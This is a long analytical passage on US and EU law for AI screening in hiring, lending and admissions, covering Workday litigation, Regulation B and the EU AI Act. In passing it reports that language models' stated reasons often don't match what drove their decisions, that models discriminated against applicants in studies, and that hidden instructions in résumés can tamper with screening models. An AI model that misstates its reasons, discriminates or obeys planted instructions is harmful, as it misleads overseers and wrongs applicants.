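The CFPB bases that interpretation on the wording of the credit statute, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits and doesn't mention effects. This argument is stronger for lending than for employment, because Title VII has expressly provided for disparate impact claims since 1991. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court also looked for statutory language about the consequences of actions. NCLC disagrees with the CFPB, citing 1970s committee reports that endorsed the effects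 test and noting that Congress has amended the credit statute several times without rejecting it. In 1994, eight federal bodies agreed that the credit statute allowed disparate impact claims.

The CFPB's final rule removes much of the legal pressure on lenders to look for unintended harm in models that don't use race. Bloomberg Law's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* reports that a former senior CFPB official called the rule an open invitation to discriminate by race, but that overstates the change because intentional discrimination remains illegal.

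Two nonprofit fair housing and lending groups and two private consultancies sued the CFPB on 27 May, as Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) reports. They argue that the CFPB exceeded its authority, ignored required procedures and acted arbitrarily. They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect as planned. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, both sides agreed to seek a ruling without a trial.

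### Does the doctrine push employers towards decisions based on race?

The main objection to disparate impact liability is that employers may discriminate to avoid it. Almost any job requirement excludes some groups more than others, and validation studies and lawsuits are expensive, so an employer may find it cheaper to equalize selection rates across groups. A language model makes this easy, since a company can try different prompts until every group's impact ratio is above 0.8, whether or not the final prompt selects better workers.

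An employer that tries to avoid disparate impact liability can commit disparate treatment, as *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows. New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, and White firefighters did better than others. The city feared a disparate impact lawsuit and threw out the results, so the successful candidates lost their chance of promotion. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would have lost such a lawsuit. The Court didn't decide whether disparate impact liability is constitutional, but Justice Scalia warned in a separate opinion that it would eventually have to.

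Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reject the Justice Department's argument in an essay summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They say that Title VII doesn't require racial proportionality, and that the department offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. They are right about the statute, since an employer with a valid practice and no equally good alternative should win even if its impact ratio is 0.71. Their criticism of the evidence is also largely fair, because the department relies on *Ricci*, judges' warnings and legal commentary, not data on how employers behave. But the lack of data doesn't show that employers face no such pressure, and New Haven did respond to it.

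The strongest argument for the doctrine is that a practice can do serious harm without anyone intending it. If a model penalizes career breaks and the penalty doesn't help identify good workers, qualified women lose interviews and the employer gains nothing. A law that covered only intentional discrimination would give those women no claim, even if the employer could remove the penalty without any loss. The argument assumes only that an employer should have a good reason for a rule that excludes more of one group, not that men and women should advance at equal rates.

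The cost of validation is a problem, especially for small employers, but it is a better reason to simplify the standards of proof than to require plaintiffs to show intent. If employers could validate a model cheaply, they would have less reason to adjust its results by race.

Timing also matters. In *Ricci*, the Court said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to make it fair to people of every race. An employer that compares models on sample applications before advertising a job therefore takes less legal risk than one that discards a ranking of real applicants because it dislikes the racial breakdown.

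The Justice Department is stricter, and treats even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. It might therefore object to an employer that had two equally accurate models and chose one in order to make selection rates more equal across races. Yet the department also treats a refusal to adopt an equally effective, less harmful alternative as a sign of discrimination, so an employer would struggle to satisfy both positions. An employer would have a stronger defence if it removed a criterion because the criterion didn't predict performance, and kept the evidence.

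### A Supreme Court case on neutral policies

No court appears to have ruled yet on the Justice Department's interpretation of Title VII. On 19 October 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a related case about school admissions, *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026). According to the docket, the Court will decide whether someone challenging a neutral admissions policy as racially discriminatory must show that the racial group it allegedly targeted did worse overall relative to its share of the applicants.

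Suppose a group makes up 40% of a school's applicants and its share of the places falls from 70% to 50% under a new policy. Its share of the places is still larger than its share of the applicants. Appeals courts disagree about such cases, as Bloomberg Law's *US Law Week Feb. 2026 Circuit Split Review* (2026) explains. Some require harm to the group as a whole before they apply the strictest constitutional test, while others accept harm to an individual student.

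The case concerns the Constitution and public schools, so it won't directly decide what Title VII requires of private employers. It could still affect how the doctrine works in employment, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*. If the Court makes it easier to challenge neutral policies, employers may be more cautious about choosing a model because of its effect on racial selection rates. The association's brief is due on 10 December 2026 and the school board's on 19 January 2027.

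## Who is liable in the United States, and what must applicants be told?

Employers are still subject to discrimination law when they use another company's software to reject applicants. Whether the company that sells the software is also liable is less settled, and a federal case against Workday is testing that question. Federal law gives people a right to an explanation when a lender refuses them, but in hiring that right depends largely on the state and on whether courts treat an AI score like a background check.

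### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. People submitted more than 356 million applications through it in 2024, according to testimony reported by Columbus' BIN 1230 in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Derek Mobley sued the company in February 2023.

*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) sets out Mobley's allegations. He is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, and his résumé lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. From 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools, and all of them rejected him. One job closely matched his existing contract work at Hewlett Packard. Another employer's rejection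 arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley claims that the tools have a disparate impact on Black, older and disabled applicants, partly because they rely on biased training data.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because it didn't show why a software vendor would be liable, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* Mobley added facts and filed again.

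### When a vendor acts for the employer

The federal statutes on employment discrimination define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In July 2024, Judge Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of its customers. The plaintiff, Mobley, had plausibly alleged that those customers delegated to Workday's tools the task of rejecting or advancing applicants, which employers traditionally do themselves. Lin did not distinguish between software and a person performing that task.

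Lin contrasted this with ordinary office software. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its program plays no part in deciding whom to hire. She also rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because agencies find workers for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself.

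Workday argued that the word "agent" makes only employers responsible for what their agents do. Lin answered with a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination because they wouldn't know about it, so if the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be.

The EEOC supported Mobley at this stage. It cited its guidance on AI in hiring, which it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

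The ruling applies most easily to a company that sells a finished screening product. Its implications are less clear for the developer of a general-purpose language model when an employer writes its own screening prompt. Unlike a spreadsheet, the model takes part in the decision, but the developer may not know that anyone is using it to hire. Lin's orders don't address this situation, and they describe Workday's tools as AI and machine learning, not specifically as language models.

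When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Lin therefore decided only that Workday could be liable if its tools work as Mobley says. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because a company can know that its tool has unequal effects without intending them. Mobley may ask to bring those claims back if he finds evidence of intent.

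### The age discrimination collective

In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed a collective action, a single lawsuit that people with similar claims can choose to join (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and were allegedly denied a recommendation.

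One of the tools at issue, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the job posting and the application and shows the employer whether the match is strong, good, fair or low. Workday said the tool doesn't recommend applicants or screen them out. Lin was not persuaded, partly because Workday's website advertised AI-driven job recommendations.

Workday also objected that employers use the tools differently and that applicants' qualifications vary. Lin held that all the claims shared one central question, whether the system puts people over 40 at a disadvantage. The plaintiffs had to meet only a low standard of proof, because the immediate effect of the ruling was only to notify other applicants of the case and let them join. In July 2025, Lin extended the collective to applicants assessed by HiredScore, another set of AI tools, which Workday had acquired. More than 15,000 people have joined.

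### The rulings of 2026

In March 2026, Judge Lin ruled that the federal age discrimination statute lets job applicants, as well as employees, bring disparate impact claims, HR Dive reported. The ruling is vulnerable on appeal because two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

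In June, Lin allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act to go ahead. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. She held that this was a sufficient connection to the state, wherever the applicants live. She also held that Workday would be liable under the California law for its own conduct, so the plaintiffs don't have to prove that its customers broke the law.

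The same ruling let Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer, proceed with a disability claim. Hughes alleges that hiring tools can treat medical leave, or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, as proxies for illness. Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans only because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

In May, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler had ruled that Workday need not give the plaintiffs its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and attorney-client privilege protects it, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. A company may be more willing to test its tools if opponents can't use the results in court. But the plaintiffs must now produce their own statistics on a system they don't control.

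### Workday's reply and the hearing in March

In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them represent several nationwide classes, with claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes Workday's filings.

Workday denies wrongdoing. It says that its tools assess qualifications, that each employer decides whether to turn them on, and that the employer's recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored or ranked the great majority of the 15,000 people in the collective.

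Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. If so, this is a serious gap, because the plaintiffs must eventually prove both that older applicants did worse and that the tools caused this.

Another of Workday's arguments is weaker. The company says the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the tools and from nearly 500 that had not. But most applicants would report rejections from both groups even if the tools made an offer less likely, because the 356 million applications in 2024 led to about 27 million job offers, or one for every 13 applications. Comparing the success rates of older and younger applicants in each group would be more useful.

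Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but few people would pay for a statistical expert over one lost job. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

### Kistler v. Eightfold: is a score a consumer report?

An applicant could have a claim over a secret or mistaken score without proving discrimination. *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, is a case against the company whose hiring model Anzenberg and colleagues compared with general-purpose language models. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold profiles and scores applicants without adequate disclosure. They rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which is best known for its rules on credit files but also covers background checks for jobs.

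The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to *consumer reports*, which can include information about a person's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life. A consumer report comes from a consumer reporting agency and is expected to be used for decisions about matters such as credit, insurance or employment. These agencies are businesses that regularly assemble or evaluate such information for others in return for payment.

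If Eightfold's scores are consumer reports, employers must tell applicants about them in a separate document and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of a report, an employer must give them a copy and a summary of their rights. The applicant can then dispute mistakes, which the reporting agency normally has 30 days to investigate.

Suppose a hospital's hiring system overlooks a nurse's licence and gives her a low score. She has no claim under discrimination law unless the mistake is connected to a protected characteristic. But under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, she could see the report and point out the licence before the hospital made its final decision.

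Whether the Act applies depends largely on where the information comes from. A profile that combines a résumé with data from elsewhere resembles a background check. A vendor that only compares the résumé with the employer's job posting can argue that it is processing the employer's own records. The plaintiffs can reply that the Act covers businesses that evaluate information as well as those that collect it. In 2024 the CFPB issued guidance that applied the Act to algorithmic scores of workers, but withdrew it in May 2025.

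In late November 2026, Mills still described the claims against Eightfold as allegations and reported no decision on them.

### What lenders must tell people they refuse

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B already require a US lender that refuses an applicant to send an *adverse action notice*. The notice must state the specific reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to send it.

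The reasons must be the main ones the lender actually relied on. "Your score was too low" is not enough, and neither is a reference to the lender's internal standards. If the lender relied on a credit report, it must also name the agency that supplied the report, so the applicant can check it for errors.

With a conventional scoring model, the reasons for a denial are fairly simple to identify. Suppose a lender requires 600 points and an applicant scores 560. Compared with a typical approved borrower, the applicant lost 45 points for high credit card balances, 30 for a short credit history and 5 for a recent change of job. The lender can report the card balances and the short history as the main reasons.

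A language model that reads a whole application has no such table of points. The lender could ask the model for reasons, but models' stated reasons often don't match what drove their decisions. The lender could instead change one detail of the application at a time and see whether the decision changes. This is better evidence, but some details may matter only in combination, and the decision may vary between runs even if the application stays the same.

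A lender can avoid much of the difficulty by using the language model only to extract facts and a conventional model to make the decision, but it would still need to check those facts. If the language model counts a transfer between the applicant's own accounts as a debt payment, the notice might correctly report that the lender considered the applicant's debts too high, even though the applicant doesn't have those debts.

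In guidance issued in 2022 and 2023, the CFPB said that a lender can't use a model so opaque that the lender is unable to give accurate reasons for its decisions. It also said that a lender can't pick the nearest reason from the CFPB's sample form if the real reason isn't there. Those two documents were not among the 67 pieces of guidance that the CFPB withdrew in May 2025. Even if it withdrew them, the duty to give accurate reasons would remain, because it comes from the statute and Regulation B. The 2026 changes to Regulation B did not remove it.

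### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025, the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general that it had violated state law. The case concerned Earnest's automated underwriting, not a language model.

When Earnest decided whether to refinance student loans, its model used the average default rate at the applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The college acted as a proxy, since two people with the same income and debts could get different results because of how other students at their colleges had repaid. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, failed to test its models for unfair effects, and sent inaccurate adverse action notices.

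Earnest agreed to test its models and improve its oversight of them. The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations, but it shows that a state can pursue a lender over disparate impact while federal agencies are abandoning the doctrine.

### State and city rules on hiring

Some states and cities require employers that use AI in hiring to publish statistics or notify applicants, while others make employers responsible for discriminatory results.

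| Place | Effective | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | July 2023 (start of enforcement) | Yearly independent bias audit, published results, notice to candidates |
| California | October 2025 | No discrimination through automated systems; records kept for four years |
| New Jersey | December 2025 | Justification for practices with a disparate impact, including automated ones |
| Illinois | January 2026 | No AI use with a discriminatory effect; notice that the employer uses AI |
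| Connecticut | October 2026 | No defence that an automated tool was responsible; fuller notices from October 2027 |
| Colorado | January 2027 | Notice, explanation, correction and human review |

New York City's law requires auditors to calculate impact ratios by sex and race but sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can keep using it under this law if the employer publishes the figure and notifies candidates, although using the tool may break other laws. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability discrimination, two of the kinds alleged against Workday.

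Compliance appears to be poor. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audits for 18. The others weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer with no published audit is ignoring the law or isn't covered by it.

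In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller judged the city's enforcement ineffective. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The city had also misrouted complaints. According to Mills, the city has agreed to carry out most of the recommendations. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

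Laws in Illinois and New Jersey focus on results. Illinois forbids employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, or to have it use ZIP codes as a proxy for protected characteristics. New Jersey's rules cover lending and housing as well as employment, so someone refused a loan there can challenge a neutral-looking criterion despite the change to Regulation B.

California's regulations apply existing discrimination law to automated hiring systems and can also cover vendors that act as an employer's agent. Whether an employer tested for bias can count as evidence. Connecticut's civil rights commission may also consider an employer's tests, but testing doesn't guarantee that the employer will win.

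Even with these rules against discriminatory effects, applicants still have trouble finding out that a tool disadvantaged them. New York's published audits could help if more employers produced them.

### Colorado's change of approach

Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024, SB 24-205. It would have required companies that develop or use high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. After delaying it, the legislature replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. (Mills attributes the reasonable-care duty to the new law, but it belonged to the old one.)

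The new law instead gives people rights over individual decisions. An organisation must tell them that it uses an automated system and explain the system's role if the outcome goes against them. They can correct wrong information and ask for a human review.

Being able to correct the record and ask a person to look again should help an applicant whose résumé the system misread, for example by missing a degree. It does less for a woman the system ranked lower because she took a career break. Her information is accurate, so she would have to persuade the reviewer that the break shouldn't count against her. The reviewer would see only her application, not the pattern across all the women who applied.

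Human review may also achieve little if the reviewer sees the system's recommendation first, because people mostly followed biased recommendations in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues.

Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply, so an employer can comply with every part of SB 26-189 and still be liable for discrimination. The separate duty to look for discrimination before anyone complains no longer exists.

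### Federal attempts to override the states

Before Colorado replaced its 2024 law, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. They mainly challenged the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which the new law doesn't contain.

President Trump had already criticized the Colorado law in a December 2025 executive order. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and directed officials to look for ways to withhold some federal funding from states with such laws. The administration still needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to override a state law, because an executive order can't repeal one.

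In late November 2026 there was no federal law specifically on AI in hiring, according to Mills, so an employer that recruits nationally has to follow whichever state and city rules apply. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

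## What do the EU AI Act and EU data protection law require?

In the European Union, an employer that screens applicants with a language model must follow the equality directives, which forbid discrimination, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions made by computer alone. Both have applied for years. The AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties to test, document and supervise certain systems. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties that matter most for hiring, lending and admissions until 2 December 2027.

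### Jobs, loans and university places in the AI Act

The AI Act puts its heavier duties on *high-risk systems*, most of which Annex III of the Act lists by use. The *provider*, the body that develops a system or markets it under its own name, has most of the duties. The *deployer*, the body that uses the system, has fewer. The list includes:

- in education, systems intended "to determine access or admission" to institutions at any level
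- in employment, systems for recruitment or selection, including those intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates"
- in finance, systems intended "to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score", except those used to detect financial fraud

Under the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) from the European Commission, the EU's executive, these entries still apply to a system when a person makes the final decision. An AI essay reader like Virginia Tech's would therefore almost certainly be high-risk at a European university, even though staff decide whom to admit.

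The fraud exception covers systems whose main purpose is detecting fraud, such as spotting forged bank statements. It applies even if the lender later uses the results to judge creditworthiness. The exception could therefore cover some biased systems. Toles and colleagues found that models flagged payments as possibly foreign much more often when the sender had a non-English name. A fraud checker with the same bias could delay some people's loans without being classed as high-risk.

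The draft also leaves out systems that only set the price of a loan. In Bowen and colleagues' experiment, all eight models suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants, but some showed no gap in approvals. If a lender used one system to assess borrowers and another to set rates, only the first would be classed as high-risk. If a single system did both, the whole system would be classed as high-risk.

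### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, and doesn't replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

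Systems that perform a narrow procedural task don't normally have a material influence on the decision. The Commission's examples include scheduling interviews and checking a lawyer's bar membership against the official register. Scoring or ranking applications is not a narrow procedural task, and neither is sorting documents into "useful" and "less useful".

The exemption never covers *profiling*, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's personal characteristics, such as reliability, finances or performance at work. A model that estimates how well an applicant would do a job is profiling them, even if the estimate is only one early step. That estimate can also affect every later step. The exemption is therefore mainly useful for software that handles documents without evaluating applicants.

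Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. They must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but it survived in a simpler form, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) had warned that providers could use the exemption as a loophole and asked the authorities to monitor it closely.

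### A summariser, a ranking tool and a chatbot

An employer might use a language model to shorten each résumé to half a page. The Commission's draft exempts a similar tool that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, but only because the official must review the relevant information in the reports. A résumé summariser that restates facts would probably qualify if recruiters had to review the résumés in the same way. If it adds that someone is "a strong fit", it is evaluating the applicant and loses the exemption. Recruiters may read only the summary, so an employer relying on the exemption should be able to show that its recruiters open the résumés.

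A ranking tool is much easier to classify. The draft's example, which scores candidates, labels them "high fit" or "low fit" and lists the top five, is high-risk even though recruiters can override it. If the employer connects the summariser to the ranking tool so that together they influence the decision, the draft treats them as one high-risk system.

The hardest case to classify is a recruiter who pastes applications into a general chatbot. Classification depends on the *intended purpose*, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. If a provider presents its chatbot as suitable for almost any task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission's draft treats those uses as intended. The chatbot would then be high-risk, and its provider would have the Act's duties for providers of high-risk systems.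 Forbidding recruitment in the terms of service wouldn't change this if the provider's advertisements showed recruiters using the product.

If the provider clearly excludes recruitment, an employer that uses the system to recruit may itself become the provider. Under Article 25, the provider's duties pass to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a general-purpose system, not its developer, defines the intended purpose. That view is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition, which refers to the provider's intention.

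It is also unclear whether pasting a few applications into a chatbot changes its purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Neither set of guidelines will bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In the meantime, an employer could avoid the risk of becoming a provider by telling recruiters not to use general chatbots and buying a product whose provider accepts the duties.

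### Who has to do what

The table shows what the main duties would mean for a language model that screens résumés.

| Duty | Who has it | What it would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Provider | Identify likely harms, including discrimination, and test for them throughout the system's life |
| Data quality | Provider | Use relevant, representative data and check it for bias |
| Records | Both | Provider: technical documentation. Both: automatic logs, kept for at least six months |
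| Human oversight | Both | Provider: a design that lets people override the model. Deployer: trained reviewers with authority to do so |
| Accuracy | Provider | State how accurate the model is and protect it from tampering, such as hidden instructions in résumés |
| Information | Deployer | Tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved; tell staff and their representatives before using one at work |
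| Fundamental rights assessment | Some deployers | Assess likely harms before first use |
| Explanation | Deployer | Explain the model's role in a decision to an affected applicant who asks |

The Act requires providers to test against measures and thresholds they have set in advance, but it sets no numerical threshold for fairness and has no equivalent of the American four-fifths rule. A provider could choose a paired audit and report a gap close to zero, even if the tool penalised career breaks and women's selection rate was only 0.71 times men's. The provider would have to defend its measure as suitable for the tool's purpose, and regulators could dispute that.

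The data rules fit conventional models better than language models. A company can examine the records of past applicants that it uses to train its own model, but it can't examine the text that GPT or Claude learned from if it builds a screening tool on one of them. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them, but the documentation is unlikely to show how a model treats applicants for nursing jobs in Lyon. The company would have to test the finished tool to find out.

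Accuracy raises a similar problem. A provider could measure it against recruiters' past decisions or pairs of invented applicants, but neither shows who will do good work. An employer comparing two products should therefore check what each accuracy figure measures.

The rules on human oversight require providers to design systems so that reviewers can stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. An override button alone is a weak safeguard, since people mostly followed biased recommendations in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. Deployers must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A junior recruiter who has to explain every rejected recommendation to a manager may lack that authority in practice.

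Providers of systems for hiring, lending and admissions check their own compliance and don't need an outside auditor. Breaking these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

### Which deployers must assess the effect on rights

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use it, whom it will affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then report the results to the national regulator.

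The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A bank scoring borrowers, a public university scoring applications and a public hospital ranking nurses for a job must all do an assessment, but a private manufacturer ranking engineers doesn't have to. The Spanish consumer federation CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025) criticises this limited scope and the lack of procedural safeguards. The criticism of the scope applies especially to hiring, because the rule leaves out most private employers.

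The Commission has published a draft template for the assessment and will accept comments until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Deployers will have to use the template once it is final.

### What an applicant can ask for under the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they have a right to a clear explanation from the deployer of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

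The right to an explanation covers hiring and admissions as well as credit, so it is broader than the American duty to give reasons for refusing a loan. It also applies if a person made the final decision using the model's score. But applicants have to ask for the explanation. The right applies only if the system is high-risk, so it will probably be of little use before December 2027.

### Why the EU delayed the high-risk duties

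The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

According to the law, the delay is partly due to missing technical standards. A provider that follows an official EU standard is presumed to meet the matching duty. With a standard on data quality, for example, a provider would not have to guess what "sufficiently representative" means. In 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to an October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). As of that update, they had published one standard, on quality management,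 and were still working on the rest.

National governments were also late in setting up the authorities that will enforce the rules. The Commission had until February 2026 to publish guidelines explaining which systems are high-risk, but it didn't publish a draft until 19 May (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). As of early December, it doesn't appear to have adopted a final version.

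These are good reasons to delay the technical duties, because a small company could otherwise spend heavily on a testing method in 2026 and have to replace it when the standard appeared. The same reasons are weaker for the duties to inform applicants and explain decisions. An employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell people that it uses AI to rank them, although it does need to know whether its system is high-risk.

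The main argument against the delay is that companies may put off work they should already be doing. FRA's *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025), published while the proposal was under discussion, called for timely implementation. It found that many organisations developing, selling or using AI in high-risk areas don't know how to systematically assess risks to fundamental rights. Supporters of the delay could cite the same finding to argue that companies need more time, but a later deadline also weakens companies' incentive to learn how to make these assessments.

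Some systems may escape the duties for much longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the rules will cover a system on the market before 2 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. A vendor could therefore benefit from releasing a résumé ranker in November 2027 instead of January 2028. The advantage may not last, because developers regularly retire and replace language models. But it isn't clear whether replacing the model inside a product would always count as a substantial modification. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

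### Using sensitive data to look for bias

To compare selection rates by ethnicity, an employer needs to know applicants' ethnicity. The GDPR generally forbids using such information, along with data on religion, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. (Sex and age are not on this list, so employers can use them under the GDPR's ordinary rules.)

The original AI Act made an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus extends it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI. The Parliament and Council point out that deployers can cause bias too. An employer might cause it by adding company text to the prompt, as in Karvonen and Marks's experiment. The exception already applies, so companies can start testing before the high-risk duties begin.

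An organisation may process sensitive data only if doing so is strictly necessary. According to Orrick, it must first consider synthetic or non-sensitive data, and must limit access to the sensitive data and delete it in good time. The amendment doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

A paired audit with invented applicants needs no sensitive data about real people, so an employer should usually start with one. A paired audit can't detect disparate impact, so looking for it could justify using real applicants' data if the employer has no less intrusive way to do it.

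### Decisions made by computer alone

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Examples in the GDPR's introductory text are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human involvement.

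There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation relying on a contract or consent must still let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. In guidelines from 2018, European data protection authorities accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software to remove the irrelevant ones. An employer with 400 applications would find it harder to claim that it had no other practical option.

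Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the Court of Justice limited organisations' ability to avoid it by having a person approve whatever the computer recommends. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

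The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The Court reasoned that applicants would otherwise have a gap in their legal protection, because the agency could say it hadn't made a decision and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

The reasoning in *SCHUFA* could also apply to a résumé ranker if a recruiter opens only the top 20 of 400 ranked applications. The argument for applying Article 22 is strong for the 380 applicants whose résumés the recruiter never opens and weaker for the other 20. But *SCHUFA* was about credit, and a national court would have to decide how far a particular employer relied on the ranking.

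### How much of the model must the company explain?

People subject to such decisions can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in its February 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check found that she might not be able to pay.

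The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to know, in understandable terms, which of her personal data the company had used to reach the result and how it had used them. Telling her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different could be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must submit the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

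An employer that screens résumés with a language model could follow the Court's suggestion by resubmitting a rejected applicant's résumé with one detail changed, such as two more years of experience, and reporting whether the result changed. American lenders can already use this method.

### Indirect discrimination

The EU's equality directives apply to decisions made by people, older scoring systems and language models. They forbid *direct discrimination*, the EU term for disparate treatment, and *indirect discrimination*, the EU term for disparate impact. A neutral-looking practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage can be indirect discrimination even if nobody intended the disadvantage. To defend the practice, an organisation must show that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

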